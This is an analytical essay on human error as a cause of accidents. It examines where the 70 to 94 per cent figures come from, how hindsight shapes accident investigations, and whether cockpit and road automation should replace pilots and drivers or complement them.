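# Human error as the cause of accidents, and whether machines should replace people or complement them

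## What is the case for removing people from control, and what is Chialastri's answer?

Human error is an action or omission that someone judges, usually afterwards, to have departed from what the person intended or the task required. Official and industry sources commonly attribute 70 to 94 per cent of accidents to it, depending on the sector and on who is counting. Many engineers have concluded from such figures that if people cause most accidents, machines should take over their tasks. This is called the substitution argument. Its critics reply that people also prevent accidents, and that the safest arrangement combines people and machines so that each covers what the other does badly, a view called complementarity. The airline captain Antonio Chialastri takes this view in *Automation in Aviation* (2012): "Pilots and machines are not alternatives, but complementary factors in ensuring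 flight safety."

### Automation and the control loop

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. In a cockpit, the automated task is usually part of a control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing a system's state, deciding, acting and checking the result.

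An autopilot holding altitude is a simple case, and the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots, explains the parts. When the pilot presses the altitude button, the autopilot takes the current air pressure as its target. Pressure falls with height, so if a gust lifts the aircraft fifty feet, the sensors register a drop. The computer compares the reading with the target and calculates how far to lower the nose. Small electric actuators called servos then move the control surfaces. The sensors take a new reading, and the cycle repeats until the reading matches the target.

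The autopilot will hold the chosen altitude, in the handbook's phrase, "until fuel starvation", without checking whether that altitude is still sensible. The handbook also warns that if a pilot sets a climb steeper than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, the point at which the wings stop producing enough lift. The pilot therefore sets the target and keeps monitoring the flight.

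People can hand over some parts of the loop and keep others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Chialastri uses a version with four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and eight levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At higher levels, it proposes an action and waits for approval, or gives the person a limited time to veto it. At the highest level, it chooses and acts on its own, ignoring the person. Most cockpits fall between these extremes, with different levels for different jobs.

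### The substitution argument

Some people openly argue for going to the top of that scale. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an air taxi with no pilot on board. In *Autonomy, explained*, the company names pilot error as one of the most common contributors to aviation accidents and concludes that, by eliminating it, "we're inherently making a safer system". Backers of autonomous aircraft routinely make this argument, according to The Air Current's *What a safety debate about self-driving cars means for self-flying aircraft*. People building driverless cars have made it too. Chris Urmson, who was then running Google's self-driving car project, called the driver the "least reliable part of the car" in his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*. He told the podcast 99% Invisible that taking the driver out lets engineers "remove a part of the system that you can't design".

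These are short public statements, and none of them lays out the reasoning in full. The following is a reconstruction of what the argument needs:

1. Human error causes most accidents.
2. A machine given the task would avoid those errors.
3. The machine would not add failures of comparable weight.
4. People prevent few accidents that the machine would not also prevent.

Only the first premise appears regularly in the slogans, yet the conclusion depends on the balance among all four. Let E be the number of accidents that human error causes over some amount of flying, and a the share of them that a machine would avoid. Let N be the number of new accidents the machine would bring, and P the number that people now prevent and the machine would not. Removing people makes flying safer only if

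aE > N + P.

Suppose, for illustration, that human error causes eight of ten accidents, and that a machine would avoid six of those eight but cause one of its own. If pilots had been preventing two further accidents that the machine would miss, the total would fall from ten to seven. If they had been preventing seven, it would rise to twelve, even though human error still accounted for 80 per cent of the original accidents. Removing people could also reduce accidents where human error caused only a minority of them, provided the machine caused few enough new accidents and missed few enough of those that people had been preventing.

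### Chialastri's history of accidents

Chialastri disputes the third and fourth premises, drawing on a history of why airliners have crashed. He leaves the first mostly unchallenged.

Chialastri writes that the typical accident in the 1950s and 1960s was loss of control. Fatigue, stress and heavy workload led pilots to stall the aircraft, fly it too fast or bank it too steeply. The industry responded with the autopilot, the auto-throttle (which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed) and the flight director (which shows the pilot how to steer onto a chosen path). The accident rate dropped sharply after the mid-1950s.

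In the mid-1970s it rose again. Crews were now flying sound aircraft into the ground or other obstacles, in full control but unaware of where they were. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. Chialastri blames poor cooperation between the pilots. He credits psychologists with solving the problem by developing crew resource management, a course that teaches pilots to cross-check one another, handle conflict and speak up when a colleague is making a mistake.

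Then, in the decade before he wrote, loss of control returned as a major cause of accidents, and he thinks the reason was nearly the opposite. Pilots in the 1950s had too few aids, while later pilots had so many that they could end up out of the loop, no longer following the automation closely enough to take over when it failed. Chialastri writes that automation "solved old problems but ultimately caused new and different types of accidents", which directly contradicts the view that new failures can be left out of the calculation.

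Chialastri offers little evidence beyond the timing for his 2012 claim that devices on board aircraft brought about the drop in accidents after the mid-1950s. His earlier paper, *Resilience and Ergonomics in aviation* (2011), lists radar and radio landing aids on the ground among the innovations of the same period, so better guidance from outside the aircraft may explain part of the drop.

A bigger omission from his account of the 1970s is the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the surface. The United States began requiring its airlines to carry it in 1974. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit body, credits even the basic version with reducing controlled flight into terrain, although it gave little warning of steeply rising ground. Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman*, an obituary of the engineer who developed the system,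 gives the rate of these crashes as 1.5 per million scheduled airline departures in the 1960s and 0.15 in 2015. The later version also warns of terrain ahead of the aircraft. Potter (2006), in *SE001*, a report to the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, found that no US-registered aeroplane carrying it had yet had such an accident. Two studies commissioned by the FAA concluded that it could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents they examined.

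Chialastri's account has changed on this point. In 2011 he granted that other new technology had arrived in the same years, but wrote that people "generally assumed" the psychological approach was pivotal. His 2019 slides, *Automation*, add that "GPWS helped, too", referring to the ground proximity warning system. They also add a wave of accidents around the 1980s, which he traces to airlines cutting maintenance and training. The number of waves and the explanation for the end of each evidently depend a good deal on who is interpreting the accident record.

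Still, the warning system is weak support for replacing people with machines. It takes over the monitoring, which crews had done unreliably, and sounds an alarm, but the pilots still have to fly the aircraft clear of danger. Chialastri could have used it as his best example of machines complementing people.

### The other motive

Chialastri says the industry automated its cockpits to eliminate human error and to save money. He discusses the second reason for several pages but says only that the first would need a paper of its own.

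The first argument is that automation saves fuel. Fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands to computers as signals, replace heavy steel cables and rods. Computers can also make the continuous small corrections needed to fly an aircraft whose weight sits further back than a pilot could comfortably manage by hand, and an aircraft balanced that way burns less fuel. Chialastri cites an airline industry estimate that a one per cent cut in fuel use would save the member airlines of a single country 100 million dollars a year. Maintenance gets cheaper because one computer feeds several displays, so the hangar no longer needs a spare for every dial. Training also gets cheaper because Airbus built a family of aircraft with similar cockpits, and pilots can switch between them after a short course.

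Automation also keeps airports open in poor visibility. In the 1950s, visibility of 1,000 metres could force an arriving aircraft to divert, but with modern equipment the same airport could accept it at 100 metres. Landing in thick fog is riskier, however, because the crew may have no chance to recover if the autopilot fails near the ground, as happened in a landing at Denver that Chialastri describes.

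Jonathan Lovgren, Wisk's head of autonomy, also makes a financial case for removing the pilot. He writes in *Autonomy is the Path to Everyday Aviation* that pilots can easily account for half the cost of an on-demand flight, and that removing the pilot frees a seat for another passenger.

Airlines had commercial reasons to buy much of this automation whether or not it prevented crashes. Its spread is therefore weaker evidence that the industry examined the safety case and found it sound, though the safety argument could still be correct.

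### Skill, rules and knowledge

Chialastri calls it "partially true" that people are the flawed link and that engineers should find a substitute for them. To explain which part is true, he borrows a scheme from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who sorted human activity into three levels.

Skill-based action is practised routine, such as moving the controls smoothly or responding to a familiar signal. Chialastri's example is a night flight across an ocean. The autopilot holds altitude, speed and track for hours, while pilots get tired and their attention drifts. He thinks machines have replaced people rather well here, though pilots have lost some of their own flying skills. Machines are still taking over more of this work. DeGeurin reported in *World's first commercial airplane gets OK for auto takeoff* (December 2026) that an airliner had for the first time won approval to take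 off automatically.

Rule-based action means recognising a situation and applying the rule that goes with it. For example, an engine has a maximum exhaust temperature. A machine can continuously compare the reading with that limit and, when the engine exceeds it, flash a light, sound an alarm or shut off the failed system. Pilots forget rules, misapply them, or get bored watching a needle that hardly ever moves. Chialastri is again content to let the machine do the work, and airlines have done so. Automation replaced the flight engineer, who used to monitor the aircraft's systems, although Chialastri notes some early problems as two pilots learned to run a cockpit meant for three.

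Knowledge-based action is reasoning through a situation that no rule fits, and it includes deciding whether a rule applies at all. Chialastri thinks automation should give way to the pilot in these situations. He argues that aviation is a complex system of people, technology and weather, and that nobody can write rules in advance for everything it will produce. Pilots handle what the rules don't cover with small adjustments, so habitual that managers do not see them and the pilots barely notice. He points out that production stops when workers protest by following every rule to the letter. If he is right, people are constantly preventing trouble that never appears in accident records, which casts doubt on the fourth premise.

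Chialastri labels no cockpit event as an example of this level, but a case from 1991 comes nearest. While an Airbus was cruising with the captain out of the cockpit, the co-pilot was experimenting with the flight management computer to learn how it worked. When he deleted the tenth radio beacon from the planned route, the cabin lost pressure and he had to make an emergency descent. A software fault had linked navigation and pressurisation, two functions that no pilot would have thought to connect.

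The incident is good evidence that situations arise which neither designers nor rule-writers foresaw, but it is much weaker evidence for the pilot's judgement. The co-pilot's tinkering set off the fault, and an emergency descent is a trained, rule-based response to lost pressure. Working out why the pressure had gone would have required knowledge-based reasoning, and Chialastri calls the connection "inconceivable" for the pilot.

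### Can a computer replace the pilot's judgement?

Chialastri gives the least support for his firmest claim, that no computer, "no matter how sophisticated", can replace the pilot at the knowledge level. He argues that sound judgement comes from long experience of bridging the gap between procedure and reality, and he refers readers to the literature on resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with the unexpected. He gives no count of accidents that pilots have averted and no trial of pilots against machines in unfamiliar situations. He also doesn't compare a pilot and machine working together with either working alone, which is how experimenters test for complementarity.

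Chialastri's reasoning supports a narrower claim, that automation which can only follow rules written beforehand will fail in situations those rules don't cover. That is a fair objection to the cockpit systems he was describing in 2012. To extend it to every possible computer, he would also have to show that no machine could acquire judgement from experience as pilots do, and he never argues for that. The 2019 slides make the more modest claim that an intelligent machine will not be infallible. That may well be true, but pilots are not infallible either, and the useful comparison is between their error rates.

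Parts of the 2012 chapter count against the claim. Chialastri describes a "fundamental surprise", an event so far outside a crew's experience that they "literally do not know what to do". He wants to keep pilots for exactly these moments. He attributes much of the trouble to the aircraft. An Airbus A320 has almost 190 computers, which interact in ways the crew cannot see, so pilots who once understood the whole machine now know only which button to press and roughly what should follow. His remedy is to design cockpits around the way pilots think. Pilots of the F-111, a military jet with swivelling wings, moved the wing lever the wrong way because they associated pushing forward with going faster. The designers had made the lever move forward to bring the wings forward, for slow flight.

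The machines have meanwhile improved. In September 2026, Paul's *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight* (2026) reported that a converted Cessna had crossed the United States while handling its own taxiing, take-offs, bad weather and landings. TechSpot's *Joby just flew a plane 3,199 miles across the US* (2026) adds that a safety pilot was aboard but, according to Joby, the aircraft's operator, did not help to fly it. The crossing shows that one system can combine the skills and rules of an entire journey. A single trip provides very little evidence of how the system would handle unforeseen emergencies, because they are rare.

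Wisk does not claim to have automated judgement. Its software follows fixed procedures, and the company says that its autonomy is neither artificial intelligence nor machine learning. Supervisors on the ground oversee every flight and can send the aircraft a new command. Wisk's chief financial officer, Tyler Painter (2025), said in his *Written Testimony* to Congress that "human oversight remains critical". Wisk and Chialastri both leave the hardest decisions to a person, but they differ over where that person should be and how closely that person must have been following the flight. Chialastri wants a pilot on board who is always thinking five minutes ahead of the aircraft. Wisk's *Autonomous Flight* (2022) compares its supervisor's role to that of an air traffic controller, and the company calls the job "Multi-Vehicle Supervisor".

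## Where do the figures blaming 70 to 94 per cent of accidents on people come from?

The percentages people quote to support the substitution argument's first premise come from a handful of studies and charts. Their compilers counted different things, and several warned against the conclusion that readers later drew.

### The 94 per cent figure for roads

The best-known percentage comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Between July 2005 and December 2007, its researchers investigated 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles at the scene. They recorded how the vehicle was moving beforehand, the critical event that led to the first impact, the immediate reason for that event, and other factors that probably raised the risk of a crash. NHTSA then weighted the sample to represent about 2.19 million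 crashes nationwide.

NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary, covers only the immediate reason for the critical event. The agency calls this the critical reason and says it is often the last failure in the chain of events leading up to the crash. Researchers normally assigned one per crash. If a tired driver glances at a phone, drifts over the centre line of a fast, unlit road and hits an oncoming car, the drift is the critical event and the glance is the critical reason. The researchers could list the tiredness and the lighting as associated factors, but neither would affect the summary's percentages.

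On this basis, researchers assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in 2 per cent, and could not identify it in the remaining 2 per cent. Among the crashes they assigned to drivers, 41 per cent involved recognition errors such as inattention or distraction. Another 33 per cent involved decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap, and 11 per cent involved performance errors such as overcorrecting. The rest mostly involved drivers who had fallen asleep or errors that fitted no other category.

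People were driving these vehicles, so a person was nearly always in a position to make the last mistake before the crash. A badly designed road is rarely the last thing to fail, and NHTSA estimates that road design was the critical reason in about 1,000 of the 2.19 million crashes. Yet a blind junction can make collisions more likely for decades without being the last failure before any of them.

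The 2 per cent figure for vehicles is weak for a different reason. Researchers mostly judged the vehicles from the outside, without inspecting them in detail, so they found worn tyres and bad brakes more easily than internal faults. NHTSA says the results may not represent internal problems.

Santokh Singh, the statistician who prepared the summary, also warns on its first page that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as assigning fault, and repeats the point separately for drivers, vehicles and the environment. But a resident of Weston, Maine, sent the state legislature a copy of NHTSA's summary with a note saying that drivers cause 94 per cent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 per cent, and that no data suggest vehicle safety inspections make roads safer. The resident was using the summary as evidence against inspections, although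 the researchers behind its figures had not properly inspected the vehicles.

### The Tri-Level study

Percentages above 90 predate this survey. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith collected several in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*. A 1980 British study named driver error, pedestrian error or impairment as the main contributory factor in 95 per cent of crashes. A 2001 American study concluded that a driver's behaviour had caused or contributed to 99 per cent. Smith considers the *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents*, published by a team in Indiana in 1979, the most thorough. It found that human errors and deficiencies were a "definite or probable cause" of 90 to 93 per cent of the accidents examined.

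Green's *Accident Statistics on Driver Error* quotes David Shinar, who co-wrote the study, as saying in a 1985 conference discussion that it "gets cited a lot for the wrong reason". According to Shinar, the team had identified behaviour that, had it been different, would have prevented the accident, but had never claimed that this behaviour was the cause.

The readers' mistake is understandable, because the study called its own category "definite or probable cause". But Shinar's test allows a crash to have several causes. If the driver on the unlit road had kept looking ahead, there would have been no collision, but a central barrier might also have prevented it. When investigators count causes this way, the shares for people, roads and vehicles can add up to well over 100 per cent, so if the share for people is 93 per cent, the share for everything else can still be more than 7 per cent.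 The shares in NHTSA's survey add up to 100 only because researchers normally picked one reason per crash.

Some people at NHTSA understood this. Smith notes that the full report on the survey, published in 2008, gives no overall percentage for drivers, though a reader can calculate 93 per cent from its totals. Several agency officials told Smith that they deliberately avoided speaking of causation.

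### How the figure came to promote driverless cars

NHTSA was less careful on its website. The news site Vice quotes its page on automated vehicles, which said that their potential to save lives was rooted in the "critical and tragic fact" that 94 per cent of serious crashes "are due to human error". The page treated the critical reason assigned to the driver as the cause of the crash.

Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. She told Streetsblog USA in *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* that once the number was on that page, "all of the AV [automated vehicle] people were using it" to suggest that their cars would fix the problem. She had been objecting publicly since October 2021, and in January 2022 she called on NHTSA to take the number down.

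Homendy did not believe that driverless cars would simply fix the problem, but her main complaint was about responsibility. If drivers cause nearly every crash, then planners, engineers, car makers, employers and regulators bear little blame, and the public comes to see road deaths as unpreventable. Streetsblog USA reports that NHTSA quietly removed the figure from its materials within days of her criticism. Days after that, its parent department adopted a road safety strategy built on the "safe systems" approach, which covers roads, vehicles and regulation as well as road users.

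NHTSA's researchers visited thousands of crashes and assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 per cent of them, by the weighted estimate. Some of the criticism therefore goes too far, such as Vice's claims that the statistic is "made up" and that no good evidence shows human error to be the cause of most crashes. The count is sound enough for what it measures, but others mislabelled it. Homendy accepts that road users' decisions play a part, but she gave no number when the interviewer asked how large a part.

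The figure is still cited even though it has been removed from the website. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats that NHTSA attributes 94 per cent of road crashes to driver error. The review warns that the term "human error" tends to hide the underlying reasons why systems fail, but it omits NHTSA's own warning about how to read the number.

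### Boeing's charts of primary causes

Aviation's equivalent was a bar chart of crashes by "primary cause" in Boeing's annual accident summary. The flight crew's share ranged from 55 to 80 per cent over the years.

The last of these charts, in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2006), covered 183 hull losses (jets damaged beyond economic repair) from 1996 to 2005. Investigators had determined a primary cause for 134 of them and named the flight crew in 74, or 55 per cent. They named the aeroplane in 17 per cent and the weather in 13 per cent. The 2005 edition put the crew's share at 56 per cent, or 75 of 133.

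Boeing took these verdicts from the investigating authorities, so its obvious interest in crashes not being the aeroplane's fault is a less serious problem than its omission of 49 losses. It left them out because the cause was unknown or the report had not arrived. Investigators blamed the crew for 40 per cent of all 183 losses, and the share would have been 67 per cent if they had eventually blamed the crew for all 49. The chart also counted maintenance and air traffic control separately, although people do that work too, so it measured how often investigators blamed pilots, which is narrower than human error.

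Boeing dropped the chart in July 2007. In a note at the front of that year's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*, it explained that many investigating authorities do not assign a primary cause, and that doing so can oversimplify a complex system and mislead readers. It also played down hull losses as a measure, because an old aircraft may not be worth repairing after a fairly minor accident. Only eight of the 22 hull losses in 2005 involved a death. Boeing's *2025 Statistical Summary* sorts accidents by type of occurrence, such as loss of control in flight or running off the runway.

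### Seventy to eighty per cent of aviation accidents

The other aviation figure usually leads back to Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who devised a widely used scheme for classifying the human causes of accidents. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000), they wrote that estimates in the literature attributed 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents, "at least in part", to human error.

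The only source they cited for this was their own study of the US Navy, *U.S. Naval Aviation Mishaps, 1977-92* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 1996). *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001), published a year after the classification scheme, gave the same range for civil and military flying and cited three studies, one of which was also their own work on the Navy. That study, *Human Error and Crew Resource Management Failures in Naval Aviation Mishaps*, found that over 75 per cent of serious mishaps to combat jets and helicopters were at least partly due to human error, 70 per cent of which involved the aircrew. If the 70 per cent is a share of the 75 per cent, aircrew error contributed to a little over half of the mishaps.

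*Military Aircraft Safety* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, also reported that human error contributed to 73 per cent of serious military flight mishaps. So the range is believable for military aviation. It may hold for airlines too, but data on combat jets are weak evidence for that.

The two researchers acknowledged the limits of their figure. Shappell and Wiegmann called it "overly simplistic, if not naive" to dismiss accidents as pilot error, and argued that the crew's unsafe acts are only the last of several causes. Wiegmann and Shappell described identifying the human factors behind an accident as "a tenuous practice at best". Engineers had designed most accident databases with mechanical failures in mind, so the entries on human error were sparse and badly defined.

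Later writers tend to drop these qualifications. The recent paper *Internal and external risk factors analysis on pilot precondition in Indonesia* states simply that human errors account for 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents and serious incidents. Xiao and colleagues attribute 50 to 90 per cent of accidents across safety-critical industries to human failure, and the 1996 paper on the Navy is one of the three works they cite for this figure.

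Over the 16 years that paper covered, mishaps from human error and from mechanical or environmental causes both declined, but those from human error declined more slowly. The share of accidents blamed on human error can therefore rise even when people are having fewer accidents, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean that crews have got worse. For example, a fleet might have 100 accidents a year, half of them mechanical and half involving human error. If better parts cut the mechanical accidents to 10 and better training cuts the others to 40, the human share rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

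### A falling share at US airlines

A more direct count for airlines is much lower. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) covers 558 mishaps that the NTSB investigated at US air carriers between 1983 and 2002. An experienced commercial pilot coded the errors identified in the NTSB's reports. Pilot error was involved in 180 mishaps, or 32 per cent.

The share of mishaps involving pilot error also fell steadily, from 42 per cent in 1983–87 to 25 per cent in 1998–2002. Their rate fell too, from 14.2 to 8.5 per 10 million flights, so the smaller share did not merely reflect a rise in other mishaps. Mishaps involving poor decisions fell by 71 per cent and those involving poor cooperation between crew members by 68 per cent, but carelessness showed no trend.

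Baker and colleagues think the improvement probably came from crew resource management training and from cockpit displays that help pilots avoid bad weather and see their exact position. They measured trends and did not test these explanations. If they are right, better training and instruments reduced pilots' errors, and airlines did not have to remove pilots from the cockpit.

Yet the overall mishap rate hardly changed, because mishaps without pilot error rose from 19.8 to 25.2 per 10 million flights. Many of these happened on the ground, while aircraft were parked or being pushed back from the gate. The researchers point out that other people, such as ground staff and air traffic controllers, may well have made mistakes in these cases. So their figure of 32 per cent for pilot error is compatible with a much higher figure for human error of every kind.

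It also conflicts less with Boeing's 55 per cent than it seems to. A quarter of the mishaps in the airline study involved clear air turbulence, which can seriously injure someone in the cabin without damaging the aircraft. Only 15 per cent happened during landing, when pilot error was most common, at 64 per cent of cases. In the last Boeing figures to include the chart, landings made up 46 per cent of the hull losses and fatal accidents. A sample with more landing accidents will contain more pilot error than one with more turbulence injuries and collisions at the gate, even if the pilots are equally good.

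### Shipping's 80 per cent

In shipping, the usual figure is 80 per cent, though some papers give a range of 75 to 96. Maritime writers have attributed the 80 per cent to a British research board that supposedly announced it in 1976. In *Searching for the origins of the myth* (2021), Krzysztof Wróbel looked for the source of the claim, which, as the title shows, he did not regard as an established fact. A year later, Marine Link's opinion piece *A New Approach to Maritime Safety is Needed* (2022) still described human error's responsibility for about 80 per cent of accidents as "well documented".

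### What the counts establish

NHTSA's researchers would assign the imaginary crash on the unlit road to the driver. The Tri-Level team could have named both the driver and the road. Someone compiling a chart of primary causes would have to choose one. None of these verdicts is wrong, but readers need to know the counting rule to understand the resulting percentage.

The figures support a weaker claim than the slogan. In most road crashes, and in a large but uncertain share of air accidents, a person's action was one of the things that could have gone differently. Engineers can use this to work out where an alarm or an automatic brake might interrupt the chain of events. The figures do not show that the person's action was the only place to interrupt it, and investigations often stop there for practical reasons.

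Smith accepts the 90 per cent claim as a starting point for discussing vehicle automation but not as a conclusion, partly because automation moves some of the error from the driver to the designer. The counts provide a rough and somewhat high estimate of how many accidents human error causes. They do not measure what share of those accidents a machine would avoid, which US insurers later tried to estimate from the same crashes that NHTSA had surveyed. They also do not measure how many accidents a machine would add, because people were in control in nearly all the accidents counted. The accidents that people now prevent, such as when a flight crew catches a fault in time, are missing because the counts include only accidents that happened.

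## What does it mean to say that human error caused an accident?

The phrase "human error caused the accident" can stand for any of three claims, and accident counts can support only the first:

1. The accident would not have happened if the person had acted differently.
2. The person's action was the root cause, the factor at which investigators stop and which they treat as the accident's origin.
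3. The person is to blame.

Chialastri mentions an old cockpit problem. On some aircraft, the levers for the wing flaps and the landing gear were close together and similar in shape, and pilots confused them. Suppose a pilot who has just landed means to raise the flaps but pulls the landing gear lever, and the aircraft drops onto its belly. That would not have happened if the pilot had pulled the right lever. It probably would not have happened either if the manufacturer had put the levers further apart, or had fitted a lock that kept the wheels down while they carried the aircraft's weight. The slip and the layout both pass the same test, like the driver's glance and the missing barrier on the unlit road, so passing it is not enough to make the slip the root cause. Anyone who names a root cause has to choose among the conditions and needs a reason for the choice.

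Blame depends on what anyone could fairly have expected of the pilot, given the training, time and levers available. A person can also deserve blame when their action was a fairly small part of the cause. A driver who races through a village at night deserves blame for hitting a cyclist, even if broken street lights did more to cause the collision.

### Errors that the cockpit produced

Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists working for the US military at Wright Field in Ohio, studied mistakes like the one with the levers. In 1947 they used interviews and written reports to examine 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). About half were substitutions, in which the pilot used one control while meaning to use another. A companion report, Air Materiel Command's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument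 Display* (1947), covered 270 errors in reading instruments. The researchers asked for a detailed description of an error and said they wanted to find better ways to design the instruments.

The errors clustered around particular controls and dials, whereas errors caused by carelessness should have been scattered all over the cockpit. According to Chialastri, the remedy for confusing the landing gear and flap levers was to change the levers rather than select better pilots. The two were moved apart, and a small rubber wheel was put on the end of the landing gear lever and a wing-shaped piece of plastic on the end of the flap lever.

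Fitts and Jones collected errors that people remembered and were willing to describe, and they had no count of the flights on which nothing went wrong. Their study therefore shows that pilots pulled the wrong lever in recognisable ways and that the layout of the cockpit contributed, but not how often this happened.

### Where investigators stop

Jens Rasmussen observed that the "root cause" of an accident typically turns out to be an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, he argued that identifying causes after an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". Every event has earlier events behind it, and nothing marks one of them as the origin. Investigators work backwards until they reach a familiar explanation that they know how to fix, or until the evidence runs out. A pilot's slip meets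 both conditions, because it is easy to recognise and the airline can order more training.

Attributing an accident to human error can leave out much of what caused it. In 1995, an airliner hit trees near Bradley airport in Connecticut, 310 feet below the minimum altitude for that stage of its approach. *The Limits of Expertise* (Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos, 2006) traces the collision to several factors. Air pressure was changing quickly, and the approach controller had not passed on the latest altimeter setting. The crew could not get an update from the tower, which had closed after a window broke. The altimeter was wrong by 170 feet, 70 of which came from the crew's mistake in setting it. The autopilot's altitude-hold function could let the aircraft sink another 130 feet in turbulence. An investigator looking for a crew error could find a real one, but it accounted for less than a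 quarter of the 310 feet.

In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason gave investigators terms for tracing an accident's causes to before the operator's mistake. People at the controls commit active failures, such as pulling the wrong lever, which take effect almost at once. Latent failures are decisions by designers, managers or regulators, such as putting two similar levers side by side, that go unnoticed, sometimes for years, until they combine with something else to cause an accident.

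Reason's scheme also has a weakness: a determined investigator can find latent failures after any accident, because every airline has some bad procedures, tired staff and postponed repairs. The same conditions were present on thousands of flights that landed safely. To show that a condition matters, an investigator needs evidence that flights with it go wrong more often than flights without it, and a single accident rarely provides that evidence.

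Anyone tracing the causes of an accident has to stop somewhere, and the right place depends on the purpose. An engineer reasonably stops at a part that a manufacturer can change, and a court at a person who must answer for a decision. It is a mistake to present a practical stopping point as a discovery about where the accident began. Sidney Dekker (2017) goes further in *The Field Guide*, a handbook for investigators, and denies that root or primary causes exist.

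### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Investigators also know how the flight ended, which the crew did not. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of its probability. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage. For others, Fischhoff added a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened. He chose a different outcome for each group, so most of these students read something false.

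| Outcome of the war | Average probability, students told no outcome | Average probability, students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four outcomes each. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability when they believed it had happened, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The reported ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

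In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The students overestimated what they would have known. This is the result that matters most for accident inquiries, because an investigator who promises to set aside their knowledge of the crash is trying to do the same thing. To someone who knows about the crash, a warning light that was one signal among many looks like the obvious one.

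FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One succeeded in 2021, repeating the second experiment with 890 people and finding a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. So the effect probably exists, but we can't treat Fischhoff's percentages as constants.

Outcomes also affect how people judge the decision itself. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and monetary gambles to undergraduates and told them how each turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Across five studies, they tended to rate the thinking as better when the result was good, although those who were asked said that results should not count.

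The first of those studies had only 20 participants, each of whom saw both good and bad outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found the same bias when they repeated the study with 692 people and showed each person only one kind of outcome, as happens in a real inquiry.

None of these participants were accident investigators, who have months to work and a recording of the flight. Investigators' training may also protect them to some extent. But the same confusion exists in the schemes that the industry uses to classify operators' behaviour. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a study for NASA, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) found that existing schemes conflate good behaviour with good outcomes and bad behaviour with bad outcomes. An analyst using such a scheme would tend to record a decision as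 sound if it turned out well, but as an error if worse weather led to a bad outcome.

### "Human error" as the start of an inquiry

The safety researchers David Woods, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel hold that "human error" is a judgement people make afterwards, when they know the result, and that investigators should start from that judgement and then ask why the action made sense to the person at the time. In *Behind Human Error* (1994), Woods, Johannesen and colleagues had already linked calling an action an error to knowing its outcome. Dekker traces this "new view" to Fitts and Jones.

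Dismukes and colleagues examined the 19 US airline accidents between 1991 and 2000 that the NTSB had attributed mainly to crew error. For each one, they asked why any crew in that position, knowing only what the accident crew knew, might have been vulnerable to error. Nearly two thirds of the accidents required a rapid response, usually to something very rare. In others, the crew had to judge an ambiguous situation, such as whether to continue an approach near a thunderstorm. Pilots have no formula for when to abandon such an approach, and a Lincoln Laboratory study found that flying through storm cells on approach was not uncommon. Another crew might have landed without trouble a minute or two before the accident crew guessed wrong, but investigators would still attribute the accident to crew error.

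In *Pressing the Approach*, Berman and Dismukes (2006) found that crews in two of the 19 crashes they studied tended to carry on with the original plan after conditions had changed, and that their workload compounded. They concluded that whether a crew makes errors depends at least as much on a partly random combination of circumstances as on the individual pilots. That is plausible, but 19 crashes cannot establish it without a comparison group of crews who met the same circumstances and did not crash. Dismukes and colleagues admit that there is little data on whether the accident crews behaved differently from others.

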